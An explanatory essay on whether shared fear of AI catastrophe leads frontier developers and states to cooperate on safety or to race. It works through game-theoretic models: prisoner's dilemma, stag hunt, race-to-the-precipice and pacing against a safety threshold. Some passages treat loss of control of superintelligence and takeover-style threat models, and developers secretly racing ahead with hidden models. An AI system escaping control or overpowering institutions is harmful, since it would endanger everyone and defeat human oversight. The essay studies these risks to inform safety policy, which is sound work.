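# Does fear of catastrophe make AI developers cooperate on safety? The arguments, and the record of nuclear power, aviation and chemicals

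## Who is supposed to be afraid, of what, and what would cooperation be?

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general AI models of its time. The heads of several such companies have said publicly that AI could cause catastrophic harm, from mass death up to human extinction, but they continue to compete to build it. People who study the industry disagree about how this belief affects the competition. Some expect rivals who share a danger to cooperate on safety, while others expect each to hurry for fear of what happens if someone else gets there first.

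At the end of 2026 most of the leading companies were American. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates how far the best downloadable models trailed the leaders on 3 December, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score among publicly available models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched the level an Anthropic model had reached 93 days earlier, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* places OpenAI, Google and Meta between Anthropic and the Chinese companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment of safety practices, covers nine firms: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI (now SpaceXAI), the French company Mistral, and Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai from China. It omits Moonshot and Amazon, so an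 agreement among all the companies near the front would need at least eleven signatories.

The best-known public expression of the fear is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it. Meta's leaders had not, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

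Signing committed nobody to anything. The organisers aimed only to create common knowledge, so that each worried person would learn that others worried too, and that the others knew this as well. That can matter a good deal. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that rivals may never begin to cooperate if each wrongly believes that the others do not share its concern.

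### Fear of the disaster and fear of the rival

"Fear" in this debate can be fear of what AI might do, whoever builds it (fear of the disaster), or of what follows if somebody else builds it first (fear of the rival). Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, voiced fear of the disaster in the summer of 2026: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Elon Musk voiced fear of the rival when he said that if your competitor races toward AI and you don't, "they will crush you" (quoted in Conn, 2017, *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*).

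If all the companies slow down, both the fear of AI and the fear of rivals should ease. If only one slows down, the danger from rivals grows, and the danger from AI shrinks a little at most because the others carry on. The same person or government can have both fears. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, which reports both Gao's and Zhao's remarks, adds that American companies and policymakers worry about ceding the lead to China if they slow down on their own.

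The two fears can overlap, which probably explains why people confuse them. A developer may fear its rival because it expects the rival to cause the disaster. Askell and colleagues note that a company could think its own system worse than no system and still release it, if it thought the rival's would be even worse. Such a company races because it sincerely fears catastrophe. A chief executive's fear of extinction therefore predicts very little unless we also know whose system the executive expects to cause it.

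### Four reasons to dread a disaster

Fear of the disaster can itself influence a developer in several ways. Any such fear belongs to the people who run the company, work for it or invest in it, and they may be afraid for different things.

The people who run AI companies may fear for their own lives. This motive is unusual in business, since industrial accidents mostly kill workers, customers or neighbours rather than board members. It gives leaders as much reason to fear a competitor's mistake as their own, because either would kill them. But it applies only to a disaster large enough to reach them.

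Developers may fear for their firm. President Trump appealed to this motive in September 2026, when he announced a voluntary safety agreement with AI executives and said, "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Lawsuits, fines and departing customers can bankrupt a company. But the motive weakens as the disaster grows, because a firm cannot lose more than it owns. An accident that kills a thousand people and one that kills a million may both bankrupt the firm. Askell and colleagues point out that companies may therefore give too little weight to the worst outcomes. This motive also applies mainly to the firm's own accidents.

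A developer can also fear for the industry's standing. Where firms share a fate, one firm's accident damages them all, through public distrust or heavy regulation that falls on careful and careless firms alike. This gives a developer a selfish reason to care how safe its competitors are, even if the accident would happen far away and kill nobody its staff know.

People may also simply not want to kill other people. Askell and colleagues mostly analyse companies as if they sought only profit, but they call this a worst case and do not find it plausible. They warn that treating companies this way can make it come true. The psychologist Joshua Greene, whom Conn interviewed, took a darker view of people who cut corners on safety. He said that they put a private good above the public good, and that the only reason to do so is a belief that the benefits of racing go disproportionately to oneself.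 His account fits a developer who expects to survive the accident better than one who would die in it, since then the private good is at risk too.

The four motives would coincide if humanity went extinct, because no firm, industry or public would remain. They diverge in smaller disasters, which include every accident in the historical record.

### What cooperation would consist of

Companies can cooperate on safety while still competing. Two carmakers, for example, can agree on how to crash-test a car and still compete for the same buyers. Askell and colleagues model cooperation as a yes-or-no choice but acknowledge that in reality it comes in degrees. The table lists five forms of cooperation, ordered roughly by how much the cooperating company gives up.

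| Form of cooperation | What developers do | What it costs them |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety findings | Tell rivals about dangers, failures and remedies | Staff time, and some knowledge that a rival can use |
| Common tests | Measure their models in the same way and disclose the results | Unflattering comparisons, and a clearer view for rivals of who is ahead |
| Outside inspection | Let people from outside the company examine models and safeguards | Exposure of secrets and faults |
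| Common limits | Agree on what none of them will build or release, or on a level none will pass | Products and revenue |
| Slowing down together (pacing) | Hold the growth of capabilities to a speed that safety work can match | The lead itself, and possibly the business if a rival cheats |

Even the less demanding forms of cooperation can reveal useful information to competitors. Late in 2026 OpenAI published internal figures on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and proposed it as a common yardstick for the industry. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, but judged the need for shared safety measures more urgent, as the blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

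Companies need not move up the scale in order. Executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the agreement that Trump announced, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under it, each company is to have an external auditor check its safeguards, and the signatories are to meet regularly to set standards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. On paper, the companies accepted outside inspection before they had common tests. This order is understandable because an auditor who reports to a company's own board exposes the company far less than a test whose results its rivals can read.

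The upper part of the scale is also harder to police. It is easy to tell whether a company has published a finding, but whether it has kept a promise to develop its models carefully may be unclear to everyone, sometimes including the company. A company can also break such a promise unintentionally because it did not foresee what a small safety budget would lead to. Askell and colleagues note that their simple model leaves out both difficulties.

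### Some terms from game theory

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The arguments about AI developers use five of its terms.

In a collective action problem, everyone would gain if all held back, or all contributed, but each has a reason not to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes an eighteenth-century example from David Hume. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each sees that the project will fail if he does not do his part, but a thousand cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the others.

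Free riding is benefiting from other people's restraint or contributions without doing your share. Someone who dodges the tax that pays for the police still lives on a policed street, and the police budget hardly changes. The temptation to free ride depends on the size of the group. In a place with no police, the same person might gladly join a neighbourhood patrol of ten, because one member more or less makes a real difference to everyone's safety.

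An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Everyone driving on the right is an equilibrium, because a driver who switches to the left gains nothing and may die. Everyone driving on the left would be one too. A group can be stuck in an equilibrium that all its members dislike, because they would have to change together to escape it.

The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two suspects under questioning, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) has a version about swapping caps. Bill owns a blue cap but would rather have Rose's red one, and she would rather have his. Each must decide whether to give the other their cap or keep it. Suppose each values their own cap at 1, the other's at 2, and both together at 3. If Rose gives, Bill gets 3 by keeping and 2 by giving. If she keeps, he gets 1 by keeping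 and 0 by giving. Keeping is better for him either way, and the same holds for her, so the game's only equilibrium is for both to keep their caps. Each then ends with 1, when swapping would have given each of them 2.

In a stag hunt, each player wants to cooperate if the other does and to defect if the other does not. Hunters who work together can bring down a stag, while any of them can catch a hare alone. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *The Stag Hunt*, describes a tension between risk and mutual benefit. *Making Good Choices*, a textbook of practical reasoning, gives the example of group work that succeeds only if everybody contributes. Suppose a finished project is worth 3 to each student, an afternoon off is worth 1, and an afternoon of work on a project that the others have abandoned is worth 0. Everyone working is an equilibrium, and so is everyone leaving. A student who thinks the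 others will stay with probability *p* expects 3*p* from working and 1 from leaving, and so should work if *p* is above one third.

Trust is therefore enough for cooperation in a stag hunt, but it doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma. A student who is certain that the others will work has every reason to work too. But even if Bill is certain that Rose will hand over her cap, he does better by keeping his own. They will swap only if somebody changes the payoffs, for instance by adding a penalty for keeping one's own cap. Askell and colleagues conclude that the stag hunt is the easier problem, because any change that would solve a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, and the reverse is not true.

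### How one could tell that fear was the cause

If AI developers cooperate on a safety measure, fear of disaster is only one possible reason. Safe products sell better and bring fewer lawsuits. A law may require the measure, or the companies may hope to prevent a law by acting first. Askell and colleagues note that this is sometimes the purpose of industry self-regulation, in which firms set safety rules and apply them to one another. The companies may also want attention, since a warning that their product could end the world implies that it is powerful. The headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the question of whether the extinction statement was a marketing ploy.

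The most useful clue to a developer's motive is how much it gives up. A signature requires almost no sacrifice, so it shows little about motive. A measure that loses money, that no law demands and that customers never see is much harder to explain without fear or conscience. OpenAI's perplexity figures do fairly well by this standard, because publishing them gave rivals something of value. But OpenAI also won praise for releasing them, so it may have wanted good publicity. The same motive could explain any improvement in a company's safety grades, which the Future of Life Institute publishes to put reputational pressure on companies.

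Timing also helps to identify the motive. Cooperation that begins soon after a frightening event, before any bill or contract calls for it, suggests fear. Cooperation that fades once the threat of regulation has passed was probably a response to that threat. The two motives are hard to separate, because fear for the industry's standing is partly fear of regulation. A reasonable test is whether the firm is trying to prevent an accident. A firm that does so because of the rules that would follow is still acting from fear of disaster, whereas one that adopts a code of conduct to stop a bill already before the legislature is not.

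Another test is to compare companies that face the same laws and the same market. If fear drives cooperation, the companies with more frightened leaders should cooperate more. The White House accord doesn't show this pattern. Meta's leaders did not sign the 2023 statement, but Mark Zuckerberg signed the accord alongside Dario Amodei. Views may have changed in three years, and even leaders who weren't afraid would be willing to make a promise that required so little. Private records would be better evidence than either document, particularly minutes or messages in which executives explained their reasons to one another.

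We also cannot infer from a failure to cooperate that nobody was afraid. In a stag hunt, for example, hunters who all want the stag will still go after hares if they do not trust one another.

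## Why might a shared fear of disaster make rivals cooperate?

Whether AI developers are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma depends partly on how much they fear a disaster. A developer who expects carelessness to end in catastrophe has less to gain from it. If the expected loss is large enough, a prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt, or a game in which each developer does best by being careful, whatever the others do.

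Askell and colleagues give the general arithmetic for two companies. Each company either takes care in developing its system (cooperates) or does not (defects). A company gets *a* if both take care, *b* if it takes care and its rival does not, *c* if it is careless and its rival takes care, and *d* if both are careless. If it believes with probability *p* that its rival will take care, it does better by taking care itself when

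*p·a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p·c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*

The left side is the average result of caution, and the right side is that of carelessness. Askell and colleagues derive five factors that favour cooperation, one for each quantity: high trust (a large *p*), shared upside (a large *a*), low exposure (a *b* that does little harm), low advantage (a small *c*) and shared downside (a small *d*).

A short companion piece, OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), gives examples from other industries. The example of low advantage is USB connectors, whose makers gain little by ignoring the common standard because a non-standard plug fits almost nothing. The example of low exposure is the European Union's requirement for lead-free solder. An electronics maker that complied had little to fear from one that did not, because the other maker could not sell its goods in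 the EU. The example of shared downside is the American nuclear industry, which set up its own private inspectorate after the accident at Three Mile Island.

### What a disaster does to the payoffs

In a prisoner's dilemma with *a* = 3, *b* = 0, *c* = 5 and *d* = 1, each firm does better by being reckless, whether its rival is careful (5 rather than 3) or reckless (1 rather than 0). Now suppose there could also be a disaster that would reduce each firm's payoff by 40, and that cannot happen if both are careful.

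The result depends on how the risks combine. Each reckless firm might add a 10% chance of disaster, so that two make it 20%. Or one reckless firm might create the full 10% risk, and a second would add nothing. The table subtracts the expected loss from the original payoffs in both cases, then raises the loss from a disaster to 400.

| | Both careful (*a*) | Careful, rival reckless (*b*) | Reckless, rival careful (*c*) | Both reckless (*d*) | Better choice |
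|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disaster | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | Reckless, whatever the rival does |
| Cost 40, each reckless firm adds 10% | 3 | −4 | 1 | −7 | Careful, whatever the rival does |
| Cost 40, one reckless firm brings the whole 10% | 3 | −4 | 1 | −3 | Careful if *p* is above 1/3 |
| Cost 400, one reckless firm brings the whole 10% | 3 | −40 | −35 | −39 | Careful if *p* is above 1/39 |

The disaster is equally bad in the second and third rows, but a firm facing a reckless rival should behave differently in each. If the risks add up, the firm's own caution cuts the danger from 20% to 10%, which lowers its expected loss by 4 and costs it only 1. If one reckless firm is enough to create the full danger, the firm's caution doesn't reduce it, and the firm may as well take the extra profit.

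The game is then a stag hunt. The disaster lowers *b* and *d* equally, so it doesn't change the choice of a firm that expects its rival to be reckless. But it also lowers *c*, so a firm that expects its rival to be careful now does better by taking care than by taking advantage. If *L* is the expected loss (the probability of the disaster times the size of the loss), a firm should take care when it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is above 1/(*L* − 1). This threshold is 1/3 when *L* is 4, and 1/39 when *L* is 40. A firm that is very afraid should therefore take care even if it thinks its rival probably won't.

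But the required trust never falls to zero, because two firms that are each certain the other will be reckless will both be reckless, however terrible the disaster. Mild fear may have no effect. If *L* is below 2, which here means a disaster that causes a loss of less than 20, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

Moderate fear can even make trust harmful. Suppose the risks add up and a disaster means a loss of 15. A firm then does better being careful if its rival is reckless (a payoff of −1.5 rather than −2), but reckless if its rival is careful (3.5 rather than 3). Each firm would like the other to be the careful one. Askell and colleagues point out that in games of this kind, greater trust in a rival weakens the incentive to cooperate, because a firm that is sure of its rival's caution can free ride on it.

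### The fear has to be shared

Two firms facing the same disaster can expect different payoffs if they disagree about how likely it is, and one firm's scepticism can undo the effect of the other's fear. Suppose the disaster would mean a loss of 40 for each firm, and one reckless firm is enough to create the full risk. One firm puts that risk at 10%, the other at 1%. The sceptical firm expects to lose only 0.4, so it will be reckless whatever its rival does. A rival who knows this can't trust it to be careful, and does better by being reckless too (−3 against −4). Askell and colleagues likewise argue that a company that underrates the danger is more tempted to cut corners, so cautious companies trust it less and expect more harm from it.

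The number of companies also matters. If one reckless firm is enough to cause a disaster, each of eleven companies near the front must trust the other ten to take care. If a firm is 90% sure of each, independently, the chance that all ten take care is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, only just above the one third it needs. When the loss from the disaster is 400, being 70% sure of each is enough.

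Companies also deal with each other repeatedly, so Askell and colleagues think that models of a one-off game make cooperation look harder than it is. A company that cheats today can expect retaliation later, so it gains less from cheating, and one that takes care can expect the same in return. Trust can build over time this way, though it can also break down. A little forgiveness helps, because otherwise one misunderstanding may lead to growing suspicion. These incentives depend on companies expecting to deal with each other again, and Askell and colleagues concede that if AI advances very quickly, the contest may be closer to a single game. The same is true if the disaster kills everybody, since no one would be left to retaliate.

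### Racing against a safety threshold

A yes-or-no choice leaves out speed, which is what developers would agree on if they slowed down together. Fudenberg and Koh, economists from MIT and Columbia, model speed directly in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026). They ask when companies that care only about profit would keep to a safe pace without a government making them.

Two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds, so pausing stops its growth but does not reduce it. A safety threshold rises at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1. The threshold represents whatever makes powerful AI manageable, such as alignment research or better-prepared institutions, and the firms cannot make it rise faster.

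A disaster can strike only once the more capable firm passes the threshold, and then it may come at any moment. The rate at which disasters arrive, called the hazard, may rise as capability gets further ahead of safety. A pause does not remove the danger at once, because a system already above the threshold remains dangerous until safety catches up.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The model counts no other harm, including deaths, so the firms want to avoid disaster only because it would put them out of business. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about the wider damage would find it easier to hold back.

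The firms could race, advancing at full speed whatever happens. Or they could pace, which for two level firms at the threshold means both advancing at speed *g*. If one is ahead, the trailing firm advances at full speed to catch up, and the leader chooses whether to slow down and let it. Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger with a single number, the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the actual, changing hazard.

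The outcome then depends on two cutoffs, a lower one at (1 − *g*)(α − β) and an upper one at (1 − *g*)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 1/2, they are 0.5 and 1.

Below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium but permanent pacing is not, because the extra profit from breaking away would outweigh the danger for either firm. Between 0.5 and 1, both are equilibria, and both firms prefer pacing except at exactly 0.5. Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium but racing regardless is not, because a firm in the lead would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival never did.

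The lower cutoff is the difference between how fast profits grow when both firms race and how fast they grow when both pace. Suppose profits would grow 20 percentage points a year faster if both raced than if both paced, for as long as the race lasted. Firms that cared only about profit would then refuse to pace unless the effective hazard was at least about 20% a year. That is an appalling risk to accept, so the fear of losing one's company provides little protection in a fast-growing industry. Executives who fear for their own lives, or for other people's, should be willing to stop much sooner.

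### Why one firm cannot slow down alone

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle range with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate (how much less the firms value later profits) of 3. The leader has a capability of 0.20 and is exactly at the safety threshold, while its rival has a capability of 0.10.

If the leader slows to the threshold speed while its rival races at full speed, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has gained a short period of safety but lost its lead. Once the leader starts racing again, its expected profits come to 0.3396, relative to its initial rate of profit. Racing from the start would have given it 0.3448, so it chooses to race.

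Slowing down loses the leader only about 1.5%, and the possible gain is much larger. If the rival caught up and then both went slowly, the same formulas would give the leader about 0.370. The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks the chance that the rival will join it is more than about one in six. As in the simple stag hunt, the firms need some trust, but not much.

When two firms are level, each has even less reason to slow down alone. The danger depends on how advanced the leading firm is, so if one firm slows while the other keeps advancing, the firm that slowed faces the same risk with a worse product.

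Pacing is also easier to begin early. If capability is already far above the threshold, the firms must wait a long time for safety to catch up, and during that time they do not grow and the danger remains. If the gap is large enough, they prefer to keep racing. Two companies could therefore be willing to pace one year and unwilling a few years later, even though the danger had grown. Faster progress in safety and greater patience both make pacing easier to sustain, but neither guarantees it. Even when safety advances almost as fast as a firm can race, racing remains an equilibrium at some levels of danger.

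### Hidden models

So far, the analysis has assumed that each firm can see what the other is doing. Real companies develop and use models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between building a capability and deploying it. During the delay, a rival cannot see the new capability, which brings neither profit nor danger until it is deployed.

A firm that secretly speeds up can race at full speed until its rival notices, while the rival keeps to the agreed pace. When the rival starts racing too, the cheat has a lead of (1 − *g*) times the delay in noticing, and the rival can never close it. A longer delay gives the cheat a larger lead, so at intermediate levels of danger, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough.

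Pacing can survive a longer delay before discovery when the race is more dangerous, because the race that follows discovery is then a worse punishment. With the same α, β, *g* and discount rate, and a hazard that is constant above the threshold, the formula gives a maximum delay of about 0.09 units of time when the hazard is 0.6, and about 0.61 when it is 0.9. If the effective hazard is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any delay. But two level firms that expect each other to race will still race, however great the danger and however short the delay.

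This gives companies a selfish reason to let outsiders look at unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedding evaluators inside the companies, such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. If a firm can show that it is not secretly ahead, its rivals have less reason to speed up. Otherwise, the delay could stop companies from pacing even when all of them are frightened and would prefer to pace.

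*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a companion paper from two months earlier, models firms that cannot resume once they stop. If the firms can monitor each other only very poorly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Better monitoring removes those equilibria but tempts each firm to wait until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. The outcome also depends on trust, which here means each firm's belief that its rival is rational. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When it is intermediate, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. When it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race for ever.

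### Would racing states defeat their own purpose?

Other writers apply the same reasoning to countries, usually the United States and China. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reduce it to one inequality in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could replace human thinking in most or all economically and militarily important tasks. In their model, the country that develops AGI first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. Two countries moving at the same speed have equal chances of winning. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger.

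The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the advantage from accelerating, (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), is greater than the harm from the danger, *c*. If the advantage is smaller than the harm, they are in a coordination game much like a stag hunt. Suppose winning is worth 10 (*A*), losing is worth 2 (*B*), and a country that holds back alone has a one-in-four chance of winning (*x*). The advantage from accelerating is then 0.25 × 8 = 2. If the harm is 1, both countries accelerate. If the harm is 3, neither wants to accelerate first, but each holds back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will.

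Abraham and colleagues assume that the danger is just as great if only one country accelerates, as in the third row of the table. A country therefore has no reason to hold back alone, however large *c* is. Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries need both a shared view of the danger and ways to check what the other is doing.

They also let the contest run over many rounds, with a fixed chance that AGI arrives in each, and countries benefit from ordinary AI progress while they wait. In their analysis, when the advantage of accelerating exceeds the danger, cooperation is easier if careful development brings large benefits in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. When the danger is greater, their formula implies that expecting AGI soon strengthens the case for mutual restraint, because a country that cheats has less time to collect interim gains and the disaster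 counts for more.

Advocates of an American race to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every mental task, make two assumptions. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to survive. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that they make racing dangerous in three ways.

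A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent to an AI project has a strong reason to attack the project before it is finished, for instance by striking data centres or chip factories. An attack becomes more attractive if the project is too well guarded for the rival to steal its results, but with weaker security the rival can steal them and end the developer's lead.

The advantage would also have to come suddenly, since other countries could keep up with gradual progress or step in to stop it. But a sudden leap leaves little time to learn how to control the system, and losing control of a system that could defeat the world's armies would be terrible. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could use it to overpower their own country's institutions, so an American victory could destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect.

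Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the contest as a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will, so they think even far-from-perfect inspections could be enough.

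Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which fear of disaster does not lead to cooperation. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad as losing control. The United States will then build superintelligence, even though doing so risks everyone's life. It no longer has this reason to build if the chance of China going ahead falls below 10%. Katzke and Futerman rely on a treaty to lower that chance, and they expect cheating to be easy to spot because a superintelligence project would be distinct from civilian AI. That expectation looks weaker in late 2026, when companies sell frontier models to the public. Their argument also applies only partly to companies. OpenAI and Anthropic will not bomb each other's data centres, so loss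 of control is the danger that rival firms most clearly share.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also deny that racing is in a country's own interest. They think its advocates overestimate the prize and overlook how much one country's racing drives its opponent to race too, which is the threat that racing was meant to answer.

### How bad would the disaster have to be?

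In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) try to calculate how much fear it would take to make rivals cooperate. In their model, each of two states chooses either to race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of disaster if it wins, or to pause to make the technology as safe as possible. Winning without a disaster is worth 1, and in the harshest version of the game, losing without one is worth 0. A disaster harms both states by an amount *C*, which can be greater than 1. In the older race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, by contrast, disaster is never worse than total defeat.

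For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, the formulas give two thresholds for *C*. If *C* is below about 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. A government that would rather lose to its rival than risk extinction could easily put *C* above 1.6, and many people would put it far above 8.9. If the loser still gets 30% of what a safe winner gets, the first threshold falls to about 0.8.

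A gap between the states makes agreement harder. If one is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both go at the same speed, the laggard will join a pause only if *C* is above about 3.6. At somewhat lower values, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion. For both sides to pause, the countries and companies that are behind therefore need to be more afraid of catastrophe than those in front.

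The 15% figure is a judgement that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers, in which median estimates of the risk of human extinction are often around 5% but many respondents see at least a 10% chance of some very bad outcome. They also argue that governments are becoming more worried, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes between 2023 and 2025. However, an institute costs a government very little, so creating one is weak evidence that the government would give up a lead. Roussel and colleagues accept that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited.

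The model's most hopeful result, that a sufficiently frightened state would pause alone, depends on an unusual meaning of "pause". A pausing state can still win. When two states are evenly matched, it beats a racing rival about 18% of the time, and no disaster follows when it does. Pausing here means developing slowly and carefully, which makes the world safer because the careful state sometimes finishes first. A state that really stopped could not win, and stopping would not make its rival's system safer.

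## Why might the same fear make them race?

The case for cooperation assumes that a developer believes either that its own caution reduces the danger or that its rivals will be careful if it is. A developer that believes neither can be very afraid of a disaster and still race.

### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Much later work extends this model. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The outcome depends only on the winner's AI, which works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

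A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. When μ is large, teams differ widely in ability and taking fewer precautions seldom changes who wins, but when μ is small, it can easily put a team ahead of the others.

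Suppose that there are *n* teams and that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now one team considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth *s·e* to it, because the AI works with probability *s*, and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − *e*. The expected gain is therefore ε*se*/μ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of a disaster. The expected cost is ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

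*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*)

If μ is at least as large as *en*, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*).

More teams make the race more dangerous. With μ = 0.5 and *e* = 0.4, the risk is 37.5% with two teams, 75% with five and 89% with eleven. A team with many rivals is unlikely to win, so it seldom suffers the consequences of its own recklessness, while the benefit of a small gain in speed stays the same. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging teams to merge, and reducing enmity by building trust and sharing discoveries.

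### Enmity is a ratio of two fears

Enmity sounds like a measure of dislike, but a team can have a high *e* without hating anyone. Let *W* be the value of winning safely, *L* the value of a rival's safe win and *D* the value of a disaster, on any scale. Converting them to the scale of Armstrong and colleagues, on which winning is 1 and disaster is 0, gives

*e* = (*W* − *L*)/(*W* − *D*)

The top of the fraction is what a team loses if a rival beats it, which represents fear of the rival. The bottom is what the team loses if the winner causes a disaster, which represents fear of the disaster. Disaster always scores 0 on the converted scale, but it can still be far worse than defeat. The worse the disaster, the smaller *e* becomes.

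The table applies the formula to five teams that know nobody's capability, with μ = 0.5.

| Winning (*W*) | Rival's safe win (*L*) | Disaster (*D*) | Enmity (*e*) | Safety (*s*) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 100 | 60 | −100 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 100 | 60 | −900 | 0.04 | 1 | 0% |
| 100 | −800 | −900 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 89% |

In the first three rows, greater fear of the disaster makes the teams safer, and the risk reaches zero once *D* falls to −300. So this famous model of a race to the bottom also contains an argument for cooperation. In the last row, the disaster is as bad as in the third, but each team thinks a rival's success would be nearly as bad as the disaster. The risk is then higher than in the first row.

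The last row describes someone who thinks that losing to a rival would mean tyranny or conquest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Such officials could understand the danger and care about it. Companies that compete for revenue should have lower enmity, since their staff would be alive and probably richer if a rival succeeded safely.

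### Can teams know too much about each other?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the risk of disaster also depends on what teams know about capabilities, their own and others'. With five teams, μ = 0.5 and *e* = 0.4, the risk is 75% when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. It rises to 84% when each team knows only its own capability, and to 79% when all capabilities are public.

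A team that knows it is weak tries to compensate by taking fewer precautions. With these numbers, a team's safety level is its capability divided by 2.6. Even the strongest of the five teams, whose capability averages about 0.42, chooses a safety level of only about 0.16.

When capabilities are public, the leader needs to take only enough risk that the second team doesn't find it worthwhile to overtake. The leader's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*. If *e* is 0.4, a lead of 0.4 allows complete safety, but a lead of 0.1 allows a level of only 0.25. With five teams the average lead is about 0.08, so the leader's lead is usually too small for complete safety.

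This finding is less solid than the one about enmity. The formula for private knowledge leaves some risk even when *e* is zero, although a team that doesn't care who wins has no reason to cut corners. The model also assumes that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops that assumption in a version with two states, where a small lead may improve a state's chances only slightly. The states take fewer risks if they learn they are far apart and cut corners if they learn they are close. The first effect is stronger unless small leads are very decisive, so public knowledge is usually safer than private.

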